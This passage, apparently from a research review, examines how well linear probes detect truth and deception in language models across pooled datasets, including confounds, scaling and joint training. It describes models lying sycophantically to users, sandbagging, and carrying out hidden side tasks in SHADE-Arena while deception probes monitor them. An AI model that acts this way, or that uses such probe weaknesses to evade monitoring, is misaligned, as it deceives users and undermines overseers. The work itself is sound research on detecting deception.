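The in-domain results on summaries look more suspicious. Training logistic regression on the test datasets raised its accuracy from 64% to 90% on XSum and from 81% to 96% on CNN/Daily Mail, while no other dataset gained more than 13 points. The correct summaries came with the news articles, but GPT-4 wrote the false ones and was allowed to make them about five words longer. A probe could use differences in style or length to tell them apart. The 90% and 96% are therefore poor evidence that the probe detects truth, but the cross-task figures may be largely free of this problem.

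A classifier that sees only the words would help to settle the matter, and Liu and colleagues don't report one. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes judging a probe by how much of the gap it closes between a floor, which simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Liu and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as an approximate upper bound, so its 77.7% accuracy can serve as the ceiling. With chance as the floor, the mass-mean probe closes (70.5 − 50)/(77.7 − 50) = 74% of the gap. If the floor were instead a text-only classifier with 60% accuracy, the share would fall to 59%, and at 68% accuracy it would fall to 26%. The probe's 70.5% could therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on the accuracy of a text-only classifier, which nobody has measured.

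Liu and colleagues describe their hyperplane as separating a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, but the LLaMA and Mistral models wrote none of the answers in the data. Later findings disagree on how much this matters. *HACK* (2025) found that a probe trained on data not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's own errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a probe for Mistral-Small-24B had an AUROC within 0.02 of its usual value when it trained on text by Llama-3.1-8B. But that text was ordinary model output, whereas GPT-4 wrote the false answers in Liu and colleagues' data on request.

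### Facts or the model's own judgement

The labels in the 41 datasets mark whether a statement is true, regardless of whether the model knows it. A 7-billion-parameter model can't know the answer to every trivia question, and a probe can't detect a wrong answer if nothing in the model distinguishes it from the right one. This may be why Natural Questions is the hardest question set, where even the in-domain probe reached only 67% and the fine-tuned model 70%. Low scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence against a universal hyperplane.

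Liu and colleagues list this among their limitations. They assume that the model's knowledge usually agrees with the labels, and that the probe therefore learns to detect what the model believes. If so, the probe would miss the errors the model is most sure of.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested what a transferable correctness probe follows when the facts and the model's judgement conflict. Four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered mathematical and film questions. Lu then asked each model whether its answer was correct and kept only cases where it was confident either way. This gives four groups:

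| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The usual training data consists mostly of groups A and D, where a probe for facts and a probe for the model's own judgement would agree. Groups B and C distinguish the two, because a probe for facts should score B above C and a probe for the model's own judgement should do the reverse.

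In Lu's equation, each activation contains a correctness direction $v^{OC}$ with strength $\alpha$ and a self-judgement direction $v^{SJ}$ with strength $\beta$. A direction from the average of D to the average of A contains both. The average score of C minus that of B is then

$$4\beta^2\,|v^{SJ}|^2 - 4\alpha^2\,|v^{OC}|^2$$

This has the same form as the rule for negated statements, where the outcome depended on whether $t_G$ or $t_P$ was longer. If the self-judgement part is longer, the probe scores wrong answers the model endorses higher than correct answers it rejects, even though the probe's training labels seemed to mark correctness.

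Lu's results mostly followed the self-judgement pattern. A mass-mean probe fitted using only correctness labels ranked C above B in all eight tests on the other subject (four models, two directions of transfer). When Lu separated the two components, the self-judgement direction transferred above chance in every case, while the correctness direction scored below chance. These tests use only confident conflicts, between 249 and 2,146 answers per model and subject, so they don't show how often a probe goes wrong in ordinary use. Lu also trained on far fewer than 41 datasets.

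Liu and colleagues' results weakly suggest the same thing. On the three question-answering sets, the mass-mean probe's accuracy on LLaMA2-7b-chat was always within two points of the accuracy from asking the model, although accuracy on these sets ranged from about 57% to 83%. A probe that tracks the model's judgement would produce this pattern, but so would a probe for facts that is limited by what the model knows. Distinguishing the two would require conflict cases like Lu's, drawn from the pooled datasets. The difference matters because a lie detector should follow the model's judgement and a detector of factual errors should not.

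### The missing causal test

Unlike Marks and Tegmark, Liu and colleagues did not test whether their direction affects the model's output. They leave to future work whether moving a text's representation across their hyperplane would change the model's response to it.

Their results on fine-tuning and attention heads make a causal role plausible but don't establish it. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) comes closer to establishing one for attention heads. It uses truth scores from a base model to modify models built from it, and reports consistent improvements on hallucination benchmarks, including with Qwen3-8B and InternVL3-9B. But improving answers by adjusting truth-related heads doesn't show that those heads share a single hyperplane.

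Liu and colleagues name three further limits. They tried only logistic regression and mass-mean probing, not unsupervised methods such as CCS. Their datasets still differ from the texts people would want to check in practice. The largest model they tested has 13 billion parameters.

### Later tests of pooled training

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 41-dataset experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Ha and Vo (2025) considered collecting so many datasets too resource-intensive and looked for an alternative in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*. As a baseline, they trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on another. Their labels record whether the model's own answer was correct, and their probe is a random forest, a non-linear classifier that combines many decision trees. The accuracies below are for Llama2-7B.

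| Test dataset | Probe trained on it | Better of two other datasets | Both other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| RACE | 68.0 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| SWAG | 70.7 | 53.0 | 52.7 |
| TriviaQA | 72.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD | 70.9 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Winogrande | 66.3 | 53.1 | 53.2 |

Pooling two datasets was on average no better than training on whichever of the two transferred better, but it did protect against choosing the worse one. For example, on TriviaQA, a probe trained on Winogrande alone scored 51%, and one trained on Winogrande and SQuAD scored 62%. Two datasets are far fewer than 41, so these results don't contradict Liu and colleagues, but they show that pooling doesn't always help.

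*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports the closest later test on a newer model, training a detector on three datasets and testing it on a fourth, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With Azaria and Mitchell's neural network probe, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers) was 73.9 on TriviaQA, 67.5 on HaluEval, 65.8 on Natural Questions and 56.2 on MMLU. Training the probe to agree with a second signal, based on the model's judgement of its own answer, raised all four scores by about three to four points. The scores aren't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' accuracies, but the average is again modest and the spread wide.

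Some of the more encouraging results come from the easier in-domain setting, where every test dataset is also in the training data. *DRIFT* (2026) trained one detector on four datasets together and found strong and stable results on all four with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* likewise found that joint training works on Llama-3.3-70B, even across kinds of truth where a probe trained on one does not transfer to another. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* concluded that truthfulness is not encoded universally and called the encoding "multifaceted", because its error detectors failed on other datasets.

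## How many datasets, and how many examples from each

Collecting datasets and writing false answers for them takes work, so it matters whether a probe needs 41 datasets or only five. A simple model of pooled training shows what this number depends on. Two groups have also trained probes on increasing numbers of datasets, and their results seem to disagree.

### Why dataset-specific features average out

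The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the lengths in it. It extends the arithmetic for the 41-dataset probe to any number of datasets. As before, the difference between the average true and average false activation in dataset $i$ is a shared part $t$ plus a dataset-specific feature $f_i$. Assume that all the $f_i$ have the same length $|f|$ and are at right angles to $t$ and to one another. If a researcher pools $K$ datasets of equal size, each half true and half false, the mass-mean direction $\bar d$ is $t$ plus the average of the $f_i$. That average contains $K$ perpendicular pieces of length $|f|/K$. By Pythagoras, their combined length is $\sqrt{K \cdot |f|^2/K^2} = |f|/\sqrt{K}$. With $r = |f|/|t|$, the cosine between the probe's direction and $t$ is

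$$\cos(\bar d, t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/K}}$$

| Datasets pooled | Length of the leftover part, as a share of $\lvert f\rvert$ | Cosine with $t$ if $r = 1$ | Cosine with $t$ if $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 41 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Most of the gain in cosine comes from the first few datasets. The number of datasets needed for a given cosine grows with the square of $r$. A cosine of 0.9 takes five datasets if the specific features are as long as $t$, and 39 if they are three times as long.

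To turn cosines into accuracies, suppose that activations are normally distributed around their averages with the same standard deviation in every direction, and that $t$ is 1.5 times as long as that standard deviation. With $r = 1$, the probe's accuracy on a held-out dataset is 70% after training on one dataset, 75% after four and 77% after 16 or 41. A probe trained on the held-out dataset would get 86%, because it could also use that dataset's own feature. Adding more of the other datasets can't close this gap.

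### Cues that never average out

Now suppose that every training set also has a cue in common, say that the false texts are a little longer than the true ones. Each dataset then separates along $t + c + f_i$, and the pooled direction is

$$\bar d = t + c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i$$

The cue $c$ keeps its full length. If it is as long as $t$ and perpendicular to it, then with $r = 1$ the cosine is 0.58 for one dataset and 0.70 for 41, and it can never exceed 0.71. Even an unlimited number of datasets with this cue therefore gives a direction no better than one dataset without it.

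Testing on held-out datasets may not reveal the problem, because the probe's result improves if the held-out dataset has the same cue. If the cue is reversed in the held-out dataset, the gap between the average scores of true and false texts shrinks to $|t|^2 - |c|^2$, which is zero when $t$ and $c$ are equally long. The same formula applies to negated statements, with the polarity-sensitive direction in place of $c$.

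A cue that appears in only some of the datasets is weakened in the pooled direction, in proportion to the share of datasets that contain it. Judging by the descriptions in their appendix, Liu and colleagues used GPT models to produce the false answers for about five of their 41 training sets. If those models left a stylistic cue that was equally strong in all five, it would enter the pooled direction at about 12% of the length it has in each of them.

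Related datasets fall between these cases. The appendix describes about 36 sources, and the count of 41 seems to treat Azaria and Mitchell's six topics as six datasets. Those six probably share some of their specific features, because their sentences are similar and their labels are of the same kind. If datasets in the same task shared all of their specific features, the 41 would count as at most 14. Negations have the reverse effect, since pooling a set of statements with its negations can cancel specific features that would otherwise take many unrelated datasets to cancel.

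### The effect of more examples

With few examples, the averages themselves are noisy. If $n$ examples from one dataset add noise of squared length $s^2/n$, the unwanted part of the pooled direction has squared length

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(|f|^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}\right)$$

Adding datasets shrinks both terms, while adding examples to the same datasets shrinks only the second, so more examples eventually stop helping. In the table below, $r = 1$ and $s^2$ is 40 times $|t|^2$, a ratio chosen to make the noise from ten examples easy to see.

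| Training data | Total examples | Cosine with $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 410 examples from one dataset | 410 | 0.69 |
| 10 examples from each of 41 datasets | 410 | 0.94 |
| 800 examples from one dataset | 800 | 0.70 |
| 800 examples from each of 41 datasets | 32,800 | 0.99 |

Sampling noise can be substantial in real probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different subsets of one training distribution and found that their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. If each probe were a common direction plus independent noise, the noise would be about 1.7 times as long as the common part. Each probe would then have a cosine of 0.5 with the common direction, and the average of the ten would have a cosine of about 0.88 with it. These probes detected toxic text, and truth probes may be more or less stable. The similarity may also be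 low because many directions separate the training examples about equally well, in which case the probes could still agree on most texts.

### Adding tasks and examples in the 41-dataset study

Liu and colleagues varied the number of datasets and the number of examples from each, and measured average accuracy on the three unseen kinds of task. Accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of training tasks from one to all 14, which brought the number of datasets to 41.

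They also limited how many attention heads the probes could read. A probe trained on $K$ datasets could select at most $160/K$ heads for each one, so adding datasets didn't raise the overall limit of 160 heads.

The model fine-tuned on the same data did worse than the probes when trained on one task, and much better when trained on many. Fine-tuning can fit the quirks of a single task more closely than a linear probe can, but with varied data it can use that flexibility to learn rules that hold across tasks.

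Each dataset contributed up to 800 training examples, so the number of examples grew with the number of tasks. The second experiment helps separate the two effects. When Liu and colleagues cut the training set to as few as ten examples per dataset, about 410 in all, the probes did about as well as with 800 per dataset. Most of the gain from adding tasks therefore probably came from their variety. The researchers suggest that linear probes need little data.

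This agrees with the illustration, where going from ten to 800 examples per dataset raised the cosine from 0.94 to 0.99. With the scatter assumed earlier, that increase raises accuracy by only about one percentage point, from 76% to 77%, which would be hard to see in an average over eight test datasets.

The experiment used more than ten labelled examples per dataset, though. As described, it shrank only the training splits and still used 100 labelled validation examples from each dataset, about 4,100 in all, to choose the attention heads. Someone with only ten labelled examples per dataset might do worse.

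The simple model also doesn't match the measured accuracies. If all datasets were alike, the accuracies of the mass-mean probe trained on TruthfulQA alone (77.1% there and 50.7% elsewhere) would determine the lengths of $t$ and $f$ relative to the scatter, and pooling any number of datasets could not raise accuracy on new ones above about 55%. The pooled probe reached 70.5%. Evidently TruthfulQA has much less in common with the test datasets than the other training datasets do, or the pooled probe gained a lot from reading better heads. Either way, datasets are not interchangeable, so how accuracy changes with the number of datasets depends on the order in which they are added. Liu and colleagues describe adding the tasks in a single order.

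### Varying the number of families at a fixed size

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) varied the number of data sources while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Their training set, FIBS, has 28 families of transcripts, each with its own topic or form. In some transcripts an assistant says something it should know to be false, and in the others it doesn't.

For this experiment they trained 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. For each combination of total rows (one row is one transcript) and number of families, they put the families in a random order and took equal numbers of rows from the first few, half honest and half deceptive. They repeated this with ten orders and four types of probe:

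- an average of logistic regressions, one per layer
- an average of small neural networks, one per layer
- a probe that uses the means and covariances of activations over several tokens
- a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers

The test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and, in some episodes, also carries out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes." and "No." AUROC here is the chance that a step taken once the side task has begun scores higher than an honest step or one taken before the side task began.

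| Total training rows | Numbers of families compared | Effect of more families on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 | Too variable between orders to tell |
| 6,000 | 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 | 15 clear gains, 9 of them over a single family |
| 15,000 | Several, up to 28 | Mean changes by at most 0.015 |
| 39,000 | 14, 28 | Mean changes by at most 0.005 |

Of 108 comparisons between two family counts, 16 showed a clear gain in AUROC from more families and one showed a clear loss, of 0.003. If the number of families had no effect, about five comparisons would still look clear at the 95% level, split between gains and losses, so the gains are probably real. The gains over a single family were 0.016 to 0.049 for the two averaged probes and 0.038 for the transformer. More rows, by contrast, raised AUROC for every type of probe.

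Even the gains over training on a single family may come partly from having more data. Each family has between 1,394 and 7,522 balanced training rows, so the smaller ones can't supply 6,000 rows alone. Unless the comparison excluded them, some single-family probes were trained on less data than the probes they were compared with.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the larger runs in the FIBS experiment cover the flat part of the curve. At 39,000 rows, the experiment compares only 14 and 28 families, and in the simple model with $r = 1$, that increase raises the cosine from 0.97 to 0.98. It couldn't test a probe trained on 39,000 rows from one family, since no family is that large. At 6,000 rows, where it did include a single family and had enough data to show a difference, the clearest gains came from adding other families.

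The sources in FIBS also differ from one another much less than those of Liu and colleagues, who pooled 14 kinds of task, with a separate template for each dataset. In FIBS, 19 of the 28 families, which contain 76% of the rows, started from existing datasets and added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the assistant answers truthfully or not. One such family may cover many topics and wordings of the question. In the model's terms, the specific features are short, so averaging over more families would remove little. If $r$ were 0.3, a single family would already give a cosine of 0.96.

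The test sets add to this difference. The agents' steps in SHADE-Arena are unlike most of the training transcripts, but the same kind of question is added to both. The training and test tasks of Liu and colleagues have no such question in common.

The two studies also used different language models. Earlier studies found that probes transfer better in larger models, and a model with 397 billion parameters may represent falsehood more uniformly than LLaMA2-7b-chat, so a probe would need fewer sources to find it. This is a guess, because neither study varied the language model in these experiments.

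It is harder to explain why the number of examples mattered little in one study and a lot in the other. The type of probe may be part of the reason, since three of the four FIBS probes are non-linear and flexible classifiers usually need more data. But the average of logistic regressions also improved with more examples. That probe reads whole-layer activations from a very large model, which contain many more numbers than the selected heads of a small one, so there is more room for sampling noise.

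The measures also differ in how easily they show small gains. Raising AUROC from 0.96 to 0.97 removes a quarter of the wrongly ordered pairs, while raising an average accuracy of 70% by one point looks negligible. Liu and colleagues also used a model that lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions, and more examples can't fix that.

A third possibility is that the FIBS families share a cue other than falsehood. Probes trained on one family and probes trained on 28 would then both rely on it, and the curve would be flat even though neither tracked falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the labels and controlling for transcript length and number of messages. But the flat curve alone doesn't show whether the probes rely on such a cue or on a direction that tracks falsehood in all the families. Evidence against a shared cue has to come from test data that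 lacks it.

### Choosing breadth, size and balance

The second, third and fourth datasets are likely to matter more than the twentieth, and they should differ in the ways that could mislead the probe. After five sets of short factual statements from templates, a researcher would probably gain more from a set of conversations than from a sixth set of statements. The false examples should come from several processes, such as wrong exam options, swapped table entries and text written by different models, because a cue that all the datasets share will never average out. If a dataset has an obvious opposite, such as negated versions of its statements, adding that opposite is easier than hoping unrelated datasets will cancel the same feature.

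Under the model, it is best to spread a fixed number of labels over as many datasets as possible, and neither study clearly contradicts this. A linear probe on selected heads may need only tens of training examples per dataset, plus the data used to select the heads. A more flexible probe can use tens of thousands in total. If the score on held-out datasets still rises when the training set doubles, adding examples from the existing datasets may be the easiest way to improve the probe.

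Datasets should contribute equal numbers of examples, or be given equal weight. When the shares are unequal, dataset-specific features shrink only as much as they would with $1/\sum w_i^2$ equal datasets, where $w_i$ is the share of dataset $i$. For example, Marks and Tegmark's 11 true/false datasets contain 48,270 statements in total, 66% of them from Counterfact, so pooling them all would be equivalent to using only 2.2 equal datasets. Taking 354 statements from each, the size of the smallest, would use just 8% of the data but count as 11 datasets.

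Labels also need to be balanced within each dataset, not just overall. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of quiz answers, 80% of them true, and summaries, 20% of them true. Half of all the examples are true, but quiz answers make up 80% of the true examples and only 20% of the false ones. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one therefore gives a direction that includes 0.6 times the difference between the average quiz answer and the average summary. That difference is usually large, so the probe may mostly learn to call quiz answers true.

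None of this gives a number of datasets that works in general, because the number needed depends on how long the specific features are relative to $t$. That ratio varies with the model, the layer and the collection of datasets, and nobody knows it before training. It is also unclear what counts as one dataset, since six topics from one template can count as six datasets while a FIBS family can mix many topics. A researcher can measure the number needed in a particular case by holding out a few whole datasets that resemble the intended use, adding the rest to the training set in several random orders while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and finding where the held-out score levels off. Repeating this with a different total would show whether the probe needs more varied data or more examples.

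## Joint training on domains that do not transfer to one another

Pooling datasets averages out the features specific to each one, but this helps a probe on new data only if the datasets also share a truth direction. Two research groups studied domains (kinds of text, such as biology questions or flattering replies) where a probe trained on one domain fails on the others. Each group then trained a single probe on all its domains at once, which is pooled training, often called joint training. In both studies the joint probe worked on every domain it was trained on, but the groups drew nearly opposite conclusions about whether models have a general truth direction.

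### Seven tasks, seven directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian and colleagues collected answers from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to questions from seven datasets. Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD cover general topics, and the last two include a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP simple arithmetic, and GSM8K longer mathematical word problems. A language model judged each answer correct or wrong, and a logistic regression probe learned to predict that label from the answering model's activation at the end of the answer.

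Probes transferred mainly between tasks with similar subject matter. Those trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA worked on the other two, while the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own kind of question. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one above 0.7. Across all pairs of tasks, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how close a transferred probe came to matching one trained on the test task, so it accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

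Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the activation entries they used, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%.

They then tested several ways of combining tasks, always comparing the result with a probe trained on the target task alone:

| Probe | AUROC on the target task |
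|---|---|
| Trained on the six other tasks | Substantially lower on every task |
| Fitted on the target task, but only as a weighted sum of the six other probes | Lower |
| Trained on all seven tasks | Slightly lower |
| Sum of seven separately trained probes | About the same as training on all seven |
| Sixteen small neural networks with a learned switch, trained on the six other tasks | About the same as a linear probe trained on those six |

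The first row is the most important because it tests the probe on an unseen task. Azizian and colleagues measured how often a probe trained on six tasks accepts answers to the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong ones. Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using labeled calibration data, got closer to this target than the default threshold did. A stricter version designed for several tasks met the target but rejected most correct answers.

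| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

A probe with no information would accept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so these probes do transfer partially to an unseen task. If the scores of correct and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal spread, these averages would correspond to an AUROC between about 0.63 and 0.72. This range is rough, because averaging over tasks with different thresholds distorts the figures. On the same assumption, the 70% accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probe on unseen tasks corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

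Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled, but some of their evidence also fits directions that each combine a shared part $t$ with a task-specific part $f_i$. They argue that summing the seven probes would have caused interference if the directions had overlapped much. But directions that overlap positively reinforce one another. The sum would be $7t$ plus the specific parts, and it should work well too. A weighted sum of six probes should also fall short on the seventh task, since it can recover $t$ but not that task's specific part.

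The poor results on the left-out task are stronger evidence, though they come from only seven tasks and two layers per model (the last layer and the one at 75% depth). Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differs between facts and reasoning, so some mathematics probes might transfer better at other layers.

### Truth, flattery and inverted expectations

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and used a wider range of domains. Five are types of truth: definitional ("A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Gemini-3-Pro wrote 300 to 600 true claims for each of the first four types, then turned them into false ones by adding "not", changing a number or substituting false information. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset in which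 the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

The sixth domain is sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions after a biography that presented the user as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who stated an answer. The model switched to the user's answer about 8.5% of the time. Each lie is paired with an honest example that has the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers.

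The seventh domain, expectation-inverted lying, uses scenarios in which the context calls for a false statement, so a literally true statement would not be honest there. The domain tests whether a probe detects literal truth or honest behavior. Ying and colleagues also used older honesty benchmarks on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitional claims, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Probes trained on truth reached only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the other domains. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

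The good transfer between types of truth may be partly an effect of the design. Ying and colleagues chose the layer, the kind of probe and the tokens to read based on average transfer between the four Gemini-written types, so the scores on those types are somewhat optimistic. Adding "not" was also one way of making claims false in these types, so a probe could learn that "not" signals falsehood and use this on all four. The ethical examples don't have this problem, since "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others. Ying and colleagues checked that true and false claims overlap along the directions of greatest variance, but a cue such as "not" could lie along a direction with less variance.

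It is also unclear why the probes fail on sycophancy. Sycophancy differs from the types of truth in subject and format as well as in the motive for the false answer. For example, "I believe the best answer is (A)" is true or false only in relation to the question above it, unlike a claim about Peter Pan. Chat training seems to contribute, because transfer between sycophancy and the types of truth was better in the base versions of the models. In the Qwen models, however, this difference appeared only when the probes had much stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights).

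### A jointly fitted direction and a shared one

A jointly fitted direction separates true from false in every domain of a pooled training set. A shared direction is a component that the separate domains have in common. Joint training finds a shared direction if there is one, but it can also succeed without one. For example, if one attention head distinguished true from false only in quiz answers and another only in summaries, a jointly trained probe could combine the two.

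Suppose three domains separate true from false along the perpendicular directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. A true text in the first domain has the activation $e_1$ and a false one $-e_1$, and likewise for the others. Joint training on the first two domains gives the probe $e_1 + e_2$:

| Probe | True and false scores in domain 1 | In domain 2 | In domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
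| $e_1 + e_2$ | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$ | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

The second probe is perfect on its two training domains and at chance on the third. Adding the third domain to the training data fixes this, but the new probe would still be at chance on a fourth domain that separates along $e_4$. If the domains instead separated along $t + f_1$, $t + f_2$ and $t + f_3$, a probe trained on the first two would also work on the third, because it would contain $t$. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing on a domain excluded from training.

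In a model with thousands of dimensions, a single direction can nearly always be fitted to a handful of domains. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the average true and average false activation in domain $i$. Some direction $w$ satisfies $w^T d_i > 0$ for every domain unless a weighted sum of the $d_i$, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, equals zero. This can't happen if the $d_i$ are linearly independent. Even nearly opposite domains can share a probe, just as $t_G$ works for both affirmative and negated statements in layers where a probe trained on one kind reverses the labels on the other.

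Such a compromise usually lowers accuracy. Suppose the gap between true and false texts in each domain is four times the standard deviation of the activations, which is the same in every direction. A probe trained on one domain then has an AUROC of 0.998 on it. With seven domains whose truth directions are perpendicular, the gap along the joint direction is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, and the AUROC falls to 0.86. The loss is much smaller if texts from one domain hardly vary along the directions of the others. This is plausible because Azizian and colleagues found that most tasks form separate clusters in activation space and that the sparse probes for different tasks use mostly different entries. Joint training that loses little accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a shared direction.

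*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a case where joint training fixed a probe's failure to transfer. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may have succeeded by reading a stored copy of it, without finding a truth direction that the first probe had narrowly missed.

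In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on ally conversations under different system prompts both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, however, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, so perfect performance on the training domain doesn't determine how a probe performs on an unseen one.

Ying and colleagues report no test in their appendices that leaves out one domain at a time. The closest evidence comes from the older honesty benchmarks. The joint training set appears to contain the five types of truth and the two kinds of lying but not these benchmarks. The joint probe came close to the best single-domain probe both on its training domains and on unseen data, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which single domain will transfer best. But this shows only that joint training preserved transfer that at least one single-domain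 probe already had. It doesn't show how joint training would do on a domain that no single-domain probe can handle, as was the case for sycophancy before Ying and colleagues added it to the training data.

### A better measure of similarity between probes

Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument relies on the ordinary cosine, which treats all dimensions of activation space equally. Ying and colleagues point out that their activations vary mostly along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For a probe $w_A$ from the training domain and a probe $w_B$ from the test domain, it is

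$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^T\, \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^T\, \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^T\, \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test domain's activations. Take $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$, whose ordinary cosine is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$. If the activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is $(1 - 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83$. The two probes look nearly opposite but rank most texts in much the same order.

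Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine reached at least 0.957 and the ordinary cosine at most 0.553.

The close fit is less surprising once one notices that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test domain's own probe classifies that data almost perfectly, its scores nearly reproduce the labels. The weighted cosine then measures how well the transferred probe's scores follow the labels, which is nearly what AUROC measures. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) works this out for balanced classes with normally distributed scores. Let $s$ be the gap between the average true and average false score, divided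 by the standard deviation within each class. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| $s$ | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The line AUROC = 0.5 + 0.59 × $\cos_\Sigma$ matches every row to within about 0.01. The theory predicts a poor fit when the classes are unbalanced, when even the best linear probe separates the test domain poorly, or when the reference direction is a difference of means. The fit also requires the total covariance of the test data, not the covariance within the true and false groups.

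The weighted cosine can't predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on that domain. Anyone with the labels to train that probe can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is mainly useful for showing that two truth directions can be related even when their ordinary cosine is low. Azizian and colleagues' cosines are therefore weak evidence that the directions are unrelated, but the transfer failures they measured don't depend on any choice of cosine.

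A probe can also rank another dataset's examples in reverse even when the ordinary cosine between the two datasets' probe directions is near zero. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a hallucination dataset, although a probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two directions had an absolute cosine of 0.08. By the formulas above, an AUROC of 0.18 implies a weighted cosine of about −0.54.

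A different kind of probe might also transfer better. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the failure on sycophancy to fitted probes, which learn features specific to one task in addition to those the tasks share. On a Gemma model, transfer reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the probes used only a small subspace common to sycophancy and lying. This is evidence that the two behaviors share a component, but finding the subspace requires data on both, so the result does not test transfer to an unseen domain. Ying and colleagues also reported the failure on a different model.

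### Removing directions one group at a time

Ying and colleagues also looked for the general and specific directions themselves. Their first method extends iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations and repeats. For a probe direction $w$ and an activation $x$, the removal step is

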